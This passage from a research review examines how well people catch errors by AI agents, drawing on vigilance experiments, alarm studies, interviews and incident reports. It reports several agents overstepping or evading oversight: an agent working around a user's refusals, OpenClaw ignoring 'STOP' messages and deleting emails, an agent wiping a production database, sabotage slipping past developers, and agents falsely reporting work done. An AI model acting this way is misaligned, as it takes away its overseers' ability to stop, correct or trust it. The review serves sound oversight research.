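Safe outcomes were more common in these results, but there was no sign that people became better at noticing manipulation. The results provide little evidence about correction, since participants could stop a recording but not repair what the agent had done. People may also judge some pages poorly however an agent presents them. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) describes an experiment in which 39 people and six agents faced web pages with malicious content, some of it in the fine print. The agents were highly vulnerable, but many of the attacks also worked on people.

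Participants nearly always examined the agent's work before confirming an explicit request, such as one to place an order. This is more encouraging than the result with Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, but participants supervised only eight tasks in an hour-long session, so they had little time to tire of being asked.

### Taking part in each decision

A more demanding approach is to involve the user while the agent is still making decisions. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. The researchers were mostly at the University of Southern California, with one at Microsoft. Spreadsheets suit this research because a cell normally displays a number and hides its formula, so a wrong calculation can look the same as a right one.

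Eight people first tried a simple prototype on a warehouse restocking task. The agent paused after each step, described what it had done and highlighted the cells it had changed. Everyone liked being able to correct a single step, but five were reluctant to do so because they could not predict how a change would affect later steps. Four said they could see which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them. The prototype therefore only partly helped people notice errors, and their reluctance to edit was a separate obstacle to correcting them.

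Pista addresses both. It shows the formula and data behind each step, and users can ask why the agent made a choice. If a user's edit affects later calculations, Pista creates a new branch, recalculates the later steps and keeps the original version for comparison. Because users can return to the old version with a click, a false stop does less harm, so under the formula for an ideal reviewer they can object on weaker evidence.

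The timing of the pauses also changed. Participants had found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. Pista groups minor operations together and stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or when it makes a decision that shapes later steps, such as choosing between a pivot table and ordinary formulas.

In the main evaluation, 16 people used both Pista and a comparable agent without these features. With Pista, participants found errors that Sabouri and colleagues say a review of the finished spreadsheet would not have revealed. They also understood the task better and felt they had helped create the result. This suggests that taking part in each step helps people notice errors, and that local edits make errors easier to correct. But nobody can observe what a person would have missed in a review that never happened, so the strongest test would plant identical errors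 under both agents and count how many participants caught with each.

The sense of shared authorship may give people more reason to check work they have to defend. It may also make them slower to question a result they feel is partly theirs, just as doctors may resist a warning about a drug they have chosen.

Showing the user a plan at the start probably doesn't replace these later checks. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. The lower rate of problematic actions on live websites suggests that reviewing a plan can prevent mistakes caused by misunderstanding the request, but an agent with a sound plan can still write the wrong formula.

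Frequent participation takes effort, and users may not like it. In the confirmation-timing experiment, people liked the intermediate checks, which saved them time, but returning participants in Guo and colleagues' study preferred fewer interruptions. Sabouri and colleagues also describe research by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. People preferred the less demanding interfaces but performed worse with them. A developer who chose between designs by user satisfaction alone could therefore reject the one that helps users catch more errors.

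## Experiments on workload, reliability and skill

A better display can help people notice an error, but whether they do also depends on how long they have been watching, how often the machine fails, what else they have to do and how well they know the work. Psychologists have run experiments on these conditions since the 1940s, mostly with radar screens, X-ray images and simulated cockpits. Researchers have repeated few of these experiments with people supervising AI agents, so most claims about long sessions or rare errors in agent work are analogies from other monitoring tasks.

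### Length of watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his laboratory version of the task, the clock test, people watched a clock hand and reported the rare moments when it moved irregularly. Sessions lasted more than two hours, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. People reported fewer of the irregular movements as time went on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

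*The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, shows similar curves from three other laboratories, in experiments where a signal appeared about 30 times an hour. It also describes an experiment in which people responded increasingly slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, then improved after an interruption.

Thirty signals an hour is probably far more than a user of an agent would see. If two in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, someone who answered 120 approval prompts an hour would see a dangerous one about every four hours.

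*Beyond detection rate* points out that a falling detection rate may reflect less ability to spot problems or just less readiness to object. In Anthropic's test, the closest one with an AI agent, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If their ability had stayed at a d′ of 0.8, the estimate given earlier, a drop in the false-stop rate from about 4.0% to 0.7% would explain the whole decline. If the false-stop rate had instead stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. The remedies differ because a rest might restore attention but would not necessarily make people readier to object.

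The clock test also differs from an approval prompt because the clock hand moved on whether or not anyone noticed, which makes the test a better model of watching an agent that runs without asking for approval. Driving simulations are a closer model still. In one, people monitored a partially automated car for hazards during a 40-minute drive and became worse at detecting them as time passed. Detection was also worse when hazards were harder to locate or more events needed attention. Participants reported high workload and stress, so supervising a machine can be stressful even when it does most of the work.

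### Rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test how the rarity of targets affects detection. When they cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the base rate.

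The effect also appears in other tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one trial in ten. It also gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but rarity doesn't explain all of those misses, because real tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

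Visual search is closer to answering an approval prompt than the clock test is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the older vigilance experiments used signals that quickly disappeared, while a screener's image stays on the display until the screener moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it. The analogy is still loose, because a person may see the whole command without knowing what it does.

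People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, but fewer errors usually get through. In Wolfe's comparison, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so missed targets per 1,000 bags fell by a factor of 12.5. By the same arithmetic, a more reliable agent would be better even with a less attentive user, unless its remaining errors were much more harmful.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that after many images without a target, people get into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's attention as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to mind wandering. But mind wandering should make people miss common and rare targets alike.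 *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that when people looked for two kinds of target at once, they missed the rarer kind more often and were slower to find it, so expectation seems to matter too. If this also applies to supervising agents, a programmer who corrects variable names all day could still overlook a rare command that deletes a database.

### Remedies for rarity

Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly, having two people search together and adding common targets to keep searchers alert. The only one that improved detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

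*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when experimenters rewarded some targets more than others, but that how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than reward.

A more direct remedy is to plant known errors in the work so that reviewers see errors more often. In the breast-screening experiment, however, inserting known cases into the images did not improve detection over having two people read each image. A company that can afford only one of these measures might therefore do as well by paying for a second reviewer.

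How the company combines the two reviewers' answers also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. Pooling several judgements reduced both misses and false alarms in most conditions. It did not reduce misses in one study where targets made up 10% of items, because individuals missed more than half of the targets and the crowd tended to agree on the wrong answer.

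If three people review each action by majority vote and each independently misses 40% of errors, the majority misses 35%. If each misses 55%, the majority misses 57%. Stopping an action whenever any one of the three objects would cut the 57% to 17%, but it would also stop 8.7% of harmless actions if each reviewer wrongly stops 3%. Reviewers who read the same misleading summary will make the same mistakes, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

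### Reliability and competing tasks

People may also learn to look elsewhere when failures are rare. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in a flight simulation. Participants monitored an automated system for failures while they did other cockpit tasks by hand. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. Those in the constant group detected fewer of its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

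Parasuraman and colleagues called their results the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. The single-task condition complicates that description, because if constant reliability had simply made people careless, they should have missed failures even when they had nothing else to do. They seem instead to have shifted their attention to tasks that needed it more, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's later argument about optimal monitoring.

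Results also vary between tasks. In an air traffic control simulation, a computer helped people spot possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. The results did not support the experimenters' expectation that people would detect the missed conflicts less efficiently than when they worked without the computer.

For agents, the evidence is indirect. Constant reliability did harm when people were doing something else at the same time, as users commonly are while an agent runs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate was higher just after a visible failure, which also fits the cockpit result, though it comes from very few cases. To keep users alert, a developer could vary how much checking a task demands, requiring more when the agent is doing unfamiliar work. This would be more reasonable than making the agent erratic, since the extra errors would cause harm of their own.

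### False alarms and missed alarms

A monitor that flags dangerous actions spares the user from watching everything, but it makes errors. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens studied the effects of such errors on people operating simulated drones. They distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is leaving the system alone when no alarm sounds. When the alarm tended to miss failures, operators relied on it less and spent more time checking the instruments themselves, which left less time for other tasks. When it tended to raise false alarms, they responded to it more slowly. In a later experiment with Jason McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms could reduce both compliance and reliance.

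A simple formula connects this to the catch rate:

catch rate = h·c + (1 − h)·u

Here h is the share of errors that the monitor flags, c the share of flagged errors that the user stops, and u the share of unflagged errors that the user notices unaided. Suppose a monitor flags half of errors, and the user stops 80% of the flagged errors and 30% of the rest. The catch rate is 55%. A developer then makes the monitor more sensitive, so it flags 70% of errors but also many harmless actions. If the user then stops only half of the flagged errors and 20% of the rest, the catch rate falls to 41%.

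As an agent gets safer, a larger share of the alarms about it will be false, even if the classifier that raises them stays the same. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, and an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 50 were dangerous, 82% of the alarms from a classifier with those rates would be correct. If the agent took dangerous actions a tenth as often, only 31% would be correct. A user might reasonably start to take the alarms less seriously, as doctors do with poor drug alerts.

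*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their code. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. If the 94% describes developers who saw no warning, the warnings raised the detection rate from 6% to 44%. The experimenters attributed 67% of the failures to minimal code review, 22% to plausible cover stories and 11% to trust built up through routine use. Developers may catch ordinary mistakes more often, because sabotage is designed to escape notice.

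The difference between false alarms and misses may matter less when an AI gives advice on every case. In a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no evidence that the type of error changed how willing people were to follow the AI. The participants were not medical experts, and nothing in the task made one type of error worse than the other, so they may have had no reason to treat the two differently. Dixon and Wickens found the difference with an alarm that interrupts other work, which this experiment did not test.

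### Degree of automation

Automation can gather information, suggest an action, or choose and carry out the action. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser at different levels of control, then tested how they performed when it failed. People who had worked with full automation were slower to decide for themselves. They had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. Similarly, displaying an agent's command in a prompt does not ensure that the user understands the reason for it.

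Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. AI agents are well past that point. Even when an approval prompt leaves the final decision to the user, the agent has already chosen the action it proposes.

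*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation in programming. The participants were twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Each had 40 minutes with Copilot, in its older form as an assistant that answers questions and suggests code, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The students used the tools in random order and did the same type of task with both. Existing agents had failed to solve these tasks alone.

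| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The published rates imply about five correct solutions with Copilot and twelve with OpenHands, so the times come from few cases. Chen and colleagues also measured time differently for the two tools. They counted the whole session with Copilot, but with OpenHands they counted only the gaps between the agent's last action and its next one after the user's reply. The OpenHands figure therefore leaves out any effort users spent watching the agent work.

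Participants reported less mental effort with the OpenHands agent, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. The second result could be chance (p = 0.07), although participants' comments are consistent with it. One called the agent's work "kind of hidden", and another had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Participants ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to ask OpenHands to run it and explain what had changed, which makes the check depend on the system being checked.

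The experiment used a real coding agent and supports two parts of the older pattern: better routine performance and lower workload. It gives weaker evidence of poorer understanding. It does not test how well people respond when the agent fails, because Chen and colleagues did not record which errors participants noticed. Forty percent of tasks done with OpenHands ended wrong or unfinished. The agent used a model from early 2025, so its success rate is out of date, but a stronger agent would give users less practice at taking over.

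### The workload of checking

People can spend less effort overall while taking on a new kind of work. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. They found a shift from creating software towards verifying it, and 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code. Reports of time spent verifying don't measure how well people do it.

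In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the burden of verification directly. Sixty people did three Python tasks under four conditions: suggestions within the code, a chat window, a structured form for making requests, and no AI. All three AI conditions used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface. The researchers built an index of *verification load* from five behavioural measures: failures, the time before the code first compiled (became runnable), how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities.

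AI help reduced participants' immediate workload and helped them work faster and more correctly, but their stress and fatigue rose from task to task. Verification load accounted for part of the rise, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a hidden burden of checking and repairing the AI's code. That is plausible, but they did not assign verification load at random. A participant who finds a problem difficult will probably pause more, rewrite more and feel more tired, whatever the AI does. A pause may also be careful reading, so cutting the verification load index to zero would not be a sensible design goal.

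The tools in this experiment were assistants that act only on request, and most of the data came from a single session. The results are evidence that checking AI output can be tiring, but not that tired users of agents miss more errors. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research linking exhaustion to the use of too many AI tools that need oversight, but that link doesn't show that tired users of agents miss more errors either.

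Two other experiments seem to contradict each other about effort. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compared programming with and without AI on ten physiological measures. Only two differed, brain activity on one task and blinking on another, and both suggested a lower load with AI. The effect on brain activity was tiny; the experimental conditions explained about 2% of the variation. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they used it to understand existing Java code. The increase was about the same whether the code was short or long and whether or not they knew Java well.

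The tasks may explain the difference. AI takes over part of the job when people have to produce code, but when they have to understand code, they must still read it and also compare the AI's account with their own. Supervising an agent mostly means understanding what it has done, so the second experiment is probably the better guide. Its title also suggests that people may feel relieved while working harder, and so fail to notice when they have taken on too much.

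### Several drones and several agents

A person supervising several machines must also look at the right one in time. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper studied this in 2002 with people who controlled one, two or four simulated drones. Participants flew them manually, approved each action that the automation proposed, or let the automation act unless they objected. Approving each action had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This favours approval prompts over automation that acts without asking, but the result may not carry over to coding agents, which may ask about hundreds of small steps rather than the modest number of meaningful ones that a drone operator approves.

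A simple model shows how extra agents can reduce the catch rate even if the user never tires. Suppose a user checks N agents in rotation, spends t minutes on each, and can still undo an error for w minutes after it happens. The chance of reaching the agent in time is

P(in time) = min(1, w/(N·t)).

If a user checks agents in turn for two minutes each, and an error can be undone only within four minutes, a user with two agents always arrives in time. With four agents the chance is 50%, and with eight it is 25%. An alert that sends the user straight to the right agent would prevent most late arrivals, but only for errors that something detects.

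Long and colleagues built a tool to provide such alerts for coding agents. They first interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly ran several agents. Running three at once was most common, and people usually started another agent to fill the time while they waited for the first. One participant with five or six agents running described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". People managed the other agents during time they might have spent checking the first agent's work.

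They also could not have read everything the agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Three agents at that speed would write 19 to 26 times as fast as one person reads.

ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run at the same time, logs each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on a similar set with ordinary Copilot. Long and colleagues varied the order. The last three rows of the table show participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

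| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute and were much more aware of what the agents were doing. The changes in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance. A study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement, but the change in the third row was much larger. Knowing that an agent needed attention did not make people noticeably better at deciding what to tell it. One of the two participants who did not prefer the tool was "scared of giving up control" and reported thinking less hard about the code.

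This experiment directly tested one person supervising several AI agents, but it did not test how well people catch errors. Participants did not have to review code, and the researchers checked only that each completed task matched a change in the program, not that the change was right. All but one participant rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The experiment also compared two interfaces, so it does not show how the share of errors people catch changes as the number of agents rises from one to three. An experimenter could measure that by planting the same defects in each agent's work and randomly assigning the number of agents each participant supervises.

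### Skill when the machine is wrong

Skill helps most when the machine's answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

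| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as beginners to read the image correctly, though they still made the wrong call more often than not. A hospital that measured only routine accuracy could not have detected this difference. Routine accuracy could also hide differences among programmers, whose skill was associated with catching silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

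The figures do not show exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison is with correct suggestions, not with no suggestions. Some radiologists might have misread the same images unaided. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and users of a real product would probably grow suspicious at that rate. If errors were rarer, users might be less suspicious and do worse on the images where the suggestion was wrong.

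Skilled people also have to use their skill, and telling them to do so may not be enough. *Check the box!* studied people using an AI-based dashboard to select job applicants. Those who spent less time and opened fewer pages chose fewer correct applicants. People who were told about the system's errors checked somewhat more and felt better about their decisions, but they did not choose better applicants. Making people responsible for the decision did not increase checking. The extra checks, like the general checks that failed to expose silent defects in code, may not have led people to the evidence that mattered.

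## What interviews and incident reports add

In an experiment, the researcher decides which controls people have and when an error appears. Interviews can help explain why people don't use a control in their own work, and incident reports show what happens when a control fails or takes effect too late, but neither gives the share of errors that people catch.

### Why developers rarely watch an agent work

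Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used coding agents several times a week.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete (*a priori control*). They worked out a plan with the agent, and sometimes wrote a key piece of code themselves to guide it (*co-planning*). They could watch the agent run (*real-time monitoring*), and they checked what it produced (*post hoc review*).

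Most of the developers never chose to look at the agent's reasoning during a run, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly and which were easy to check afterwards. If so, not watching was sensible for those tasks, but it would be riskier with an agent that runs for hours.

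Another likely reason is that mid-task corrections often failed. One developer said an agent given new directions "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Someone who expects to restart anyway gains less from spotting a problem early. Several developers relied on crude signs of trouble instead, such as an unusually long run. This has some merit, since failed runs in the CURA tests tended to be longer.

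Developers reviewed finished work more or less closely depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would rely on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Asking for a correction created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one fault and developers felt they had to review everything again. That may discourage people from reporting small faults.

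### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to make review manageable. Each is reasonable in some cases but can miss a particular kind of error.

Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, but agents do not always do so. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected users' complaints from Reddit and found that 11.5% of the failures were departures from an agreed or expected course of action.

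Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to be good. That is hard to guarantee, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of the defects that the supplied tests missed.

Developers also skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function but is unlikely to reveal a single wrong comparison sign.

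Finally, developers trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but they may not have been able to recognise a mistake.

One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, and that they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, 1.2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If half of each agent's errors are on tasks the other also gets wrong, 5.6% of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

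Passi and Singh describe a quick check that was better suited to its task. The computational biology laboratory they studied had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A graph also showed the speed above which a leg counted as moving, and the periods when the fly was walking. He needed to know those periods because the labels are meaningless while a fly is grooming.

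Looking at the plot takes seconds and requires knowledge of flies, not of the agent's code. But it would not reveal the one-frame shift between Python and MATLAB, because the shifted lines still alternate. Finding that error would take a different check, such as comparing a few labels with the original video.

The laboratory was testing agents on prepared tasks, so its staff had more reason to examine the agent's procedure than someone who just wanted a result. The two studies are also not fully independent evidence, because Passi worked on both.

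### Why people skim prompts and skip the agent's reasoning

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

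Interviewees said there were too many requests to review and that answering them defeated the purpose of using an agent. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Deadlines had a stronger effect on some people. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked.

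People try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible, but it works only if people notice the risky requests among the routine ones. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

Many agents also show an account of their reasoning as they work. In the survey, 67.0% said they checked this reasoning or other records of the agent's activity, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing the reasoning for lack of time, or because of fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that following it too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefited from it. Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived.

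People also have good reason not to rely on an agent's stated reasoning. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident anyway. But people who skip the reasoning altogether may miss signs of trouble like those in the agent's working notes in the CURA tests.

An agent may work around a user's refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether the new approach respected them. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. Researchers should not count a logged refusal as a caught error if the agent then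 does the same harm another way.

### What people cannot report about themselves

People cannot describe errors they never noticed, so interviews cannot measure what share of errors they catch. Their accounts of their own attention are also hard to interpret. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they paid close attention without saying they read the requests carefully. They may have meant that they noticed what kind of request it was.

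Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all, while 73.0% of survey respondents said they understood them fully. This difference may be partly because only the survey offered fixed answers. Neither study drew a random sample of users. Salerno and colleagues recruited through contacts and social media, and 12 of the 17 developers in the earlier study worked at Microsoft, as did its researchers.

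Mittal and colleagues tested another problem, which is how well users remember failures. They first used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 reported failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users to recall an occasion when an agent had failed them. After that, each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure.

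Participants mentioned only 14 of the 23 categories of failure without prompting, but when they read the scenarios, at least one person recognised a failure in every category. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, though 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it. How often participants recalled a category unprompted was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it, so an interviewer who asks only what has gone wrong will hear about a limited and unrepresentative set of failures.

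Participants also rated the seriousness of each failure and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included agents bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking and reporting work they had not done. If participants are right, the share of all errors that users catch would overstate the share of serious errors they catch.

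These ratings are only expectations, because nobody in the study had to find a failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point more noticeable than those who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but anyone who had overlooked the failure would also have reported no experience of it, which would produce some of the difference on its own.

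Participants considered the failure implausible in 64 of the 365 ratings. Someone who does not believe an agent would disable a security check has little reason to look for it.

### How researchers collected 695 incidents

Incident reports describe failures that did become known. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for records that named any of 98 agent products, were tagged "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

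They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise from an interaction with people. That left 695 incidents.

Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If the same share of all 2,775 belonged, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the eligible total. None of the 23 required a new category.

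The 695 incidents also involve much more than agents that write code or use a browser, because the researchers defined "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and automatically written news alerts. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work. An agent whose user only approves its proposals counts as high autonomy, so the split does not separate incidents with approval prompts from those with auto-approve.

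### When people cannot stop an agent in time

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. Two of the 12 concern attempts to stop the system.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, and this did not restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |

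In the low-autonomy cases where no one could intervene in time, the output usually reached its audience as soon as the system produced it. For example, Apple's software sent an alert naming the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place.

In the high-autonomy cases, the agent typically finished a harmful action before anyone could react. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete data. Closer watching would hardly have helped, but an approval prompt or a more limited token could have.

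The 42 failed attempts to regain control also differ in kind. Many of the low-autonomy cases involved chatbots that continued after users objected, such as Replika companions that kept making sexual advances. Those users had no separate task to halt. The high-autonomy cases are closer to a failure of stop controls. At an Australian telecommunications company, for example, an automated system kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

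### A stop command that did not stop the agent

One of the high-autonomy cases is documented almost minute by minute. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and control by chat. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

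According to Yue, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses earlier material to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction in the process.

Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer it was running on.

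Yue saw the problem, recognised it and objected within minutes. Most of the steps needed for a successful intervention had therefore worked, but the final one failed because the agent did not obey.

The wording of Yue's messages probably mattered. OpenClaw's help pages list phrases that stop a running task, but only when sent as a standalone message. Release notes for test version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) show that the developers had just added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases the software recognised. The help pages now also list "stop don't do anything". All three of Yue's commands are on the current list, but the software probably treated at least two as ordinary conversation when she sent them. The release notes do not mention her case, so this explanation is an inference from the matching phrases and the timing.

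The longer list makes a repeat less likely, but a worried user might still type "stop deleting my emails", which is not one of the listed phrases. A stop button would not depend on wording. Tests such as InterruptBench would probably not reveal this weakness, because a script delivers the user's message to the agent.

The original limit was also fragile because it existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against other requests instead of treating it as a fixed boundary. If the email account had let OpenClaw read messages but not delete them, compaction could not have removed that restriction.

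The public account relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and sources differ on how much harm the agent did. Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which cites a single news report, describes an attempt to delete emails. If Wang and colleagues are right, Yue ran to the computer too late to save those emails but may have saved the rest.

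### Why incident collections give no rates

Yue's post drew almost 10 million views, partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control. If the same failure had happened to someone unknown, journalists might never have heard about it. Even her case wasn't added to the AI Incident Database until 18 June, nearly four months later and a day after Wang and colleagues had copied the records. They cite the AIAAIC entry instead.

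The number of incidents in a collection depends on at least four quantities:

recorded incidents = actions × base rate × (1 − catch rate) × share of harmful errors made public.

Suppose two agents each take 10 million actions, 20,000 of them dangerous. Users of the first agent catch half of the dangerous actions, and one in 1,000 of the remaining 10,000 becomes public. Users of the second catch 95%, and one in 100 of the remaining 1,000 becomes public. Each agent appears in the collection ten times, although the first did ten times as much harm.

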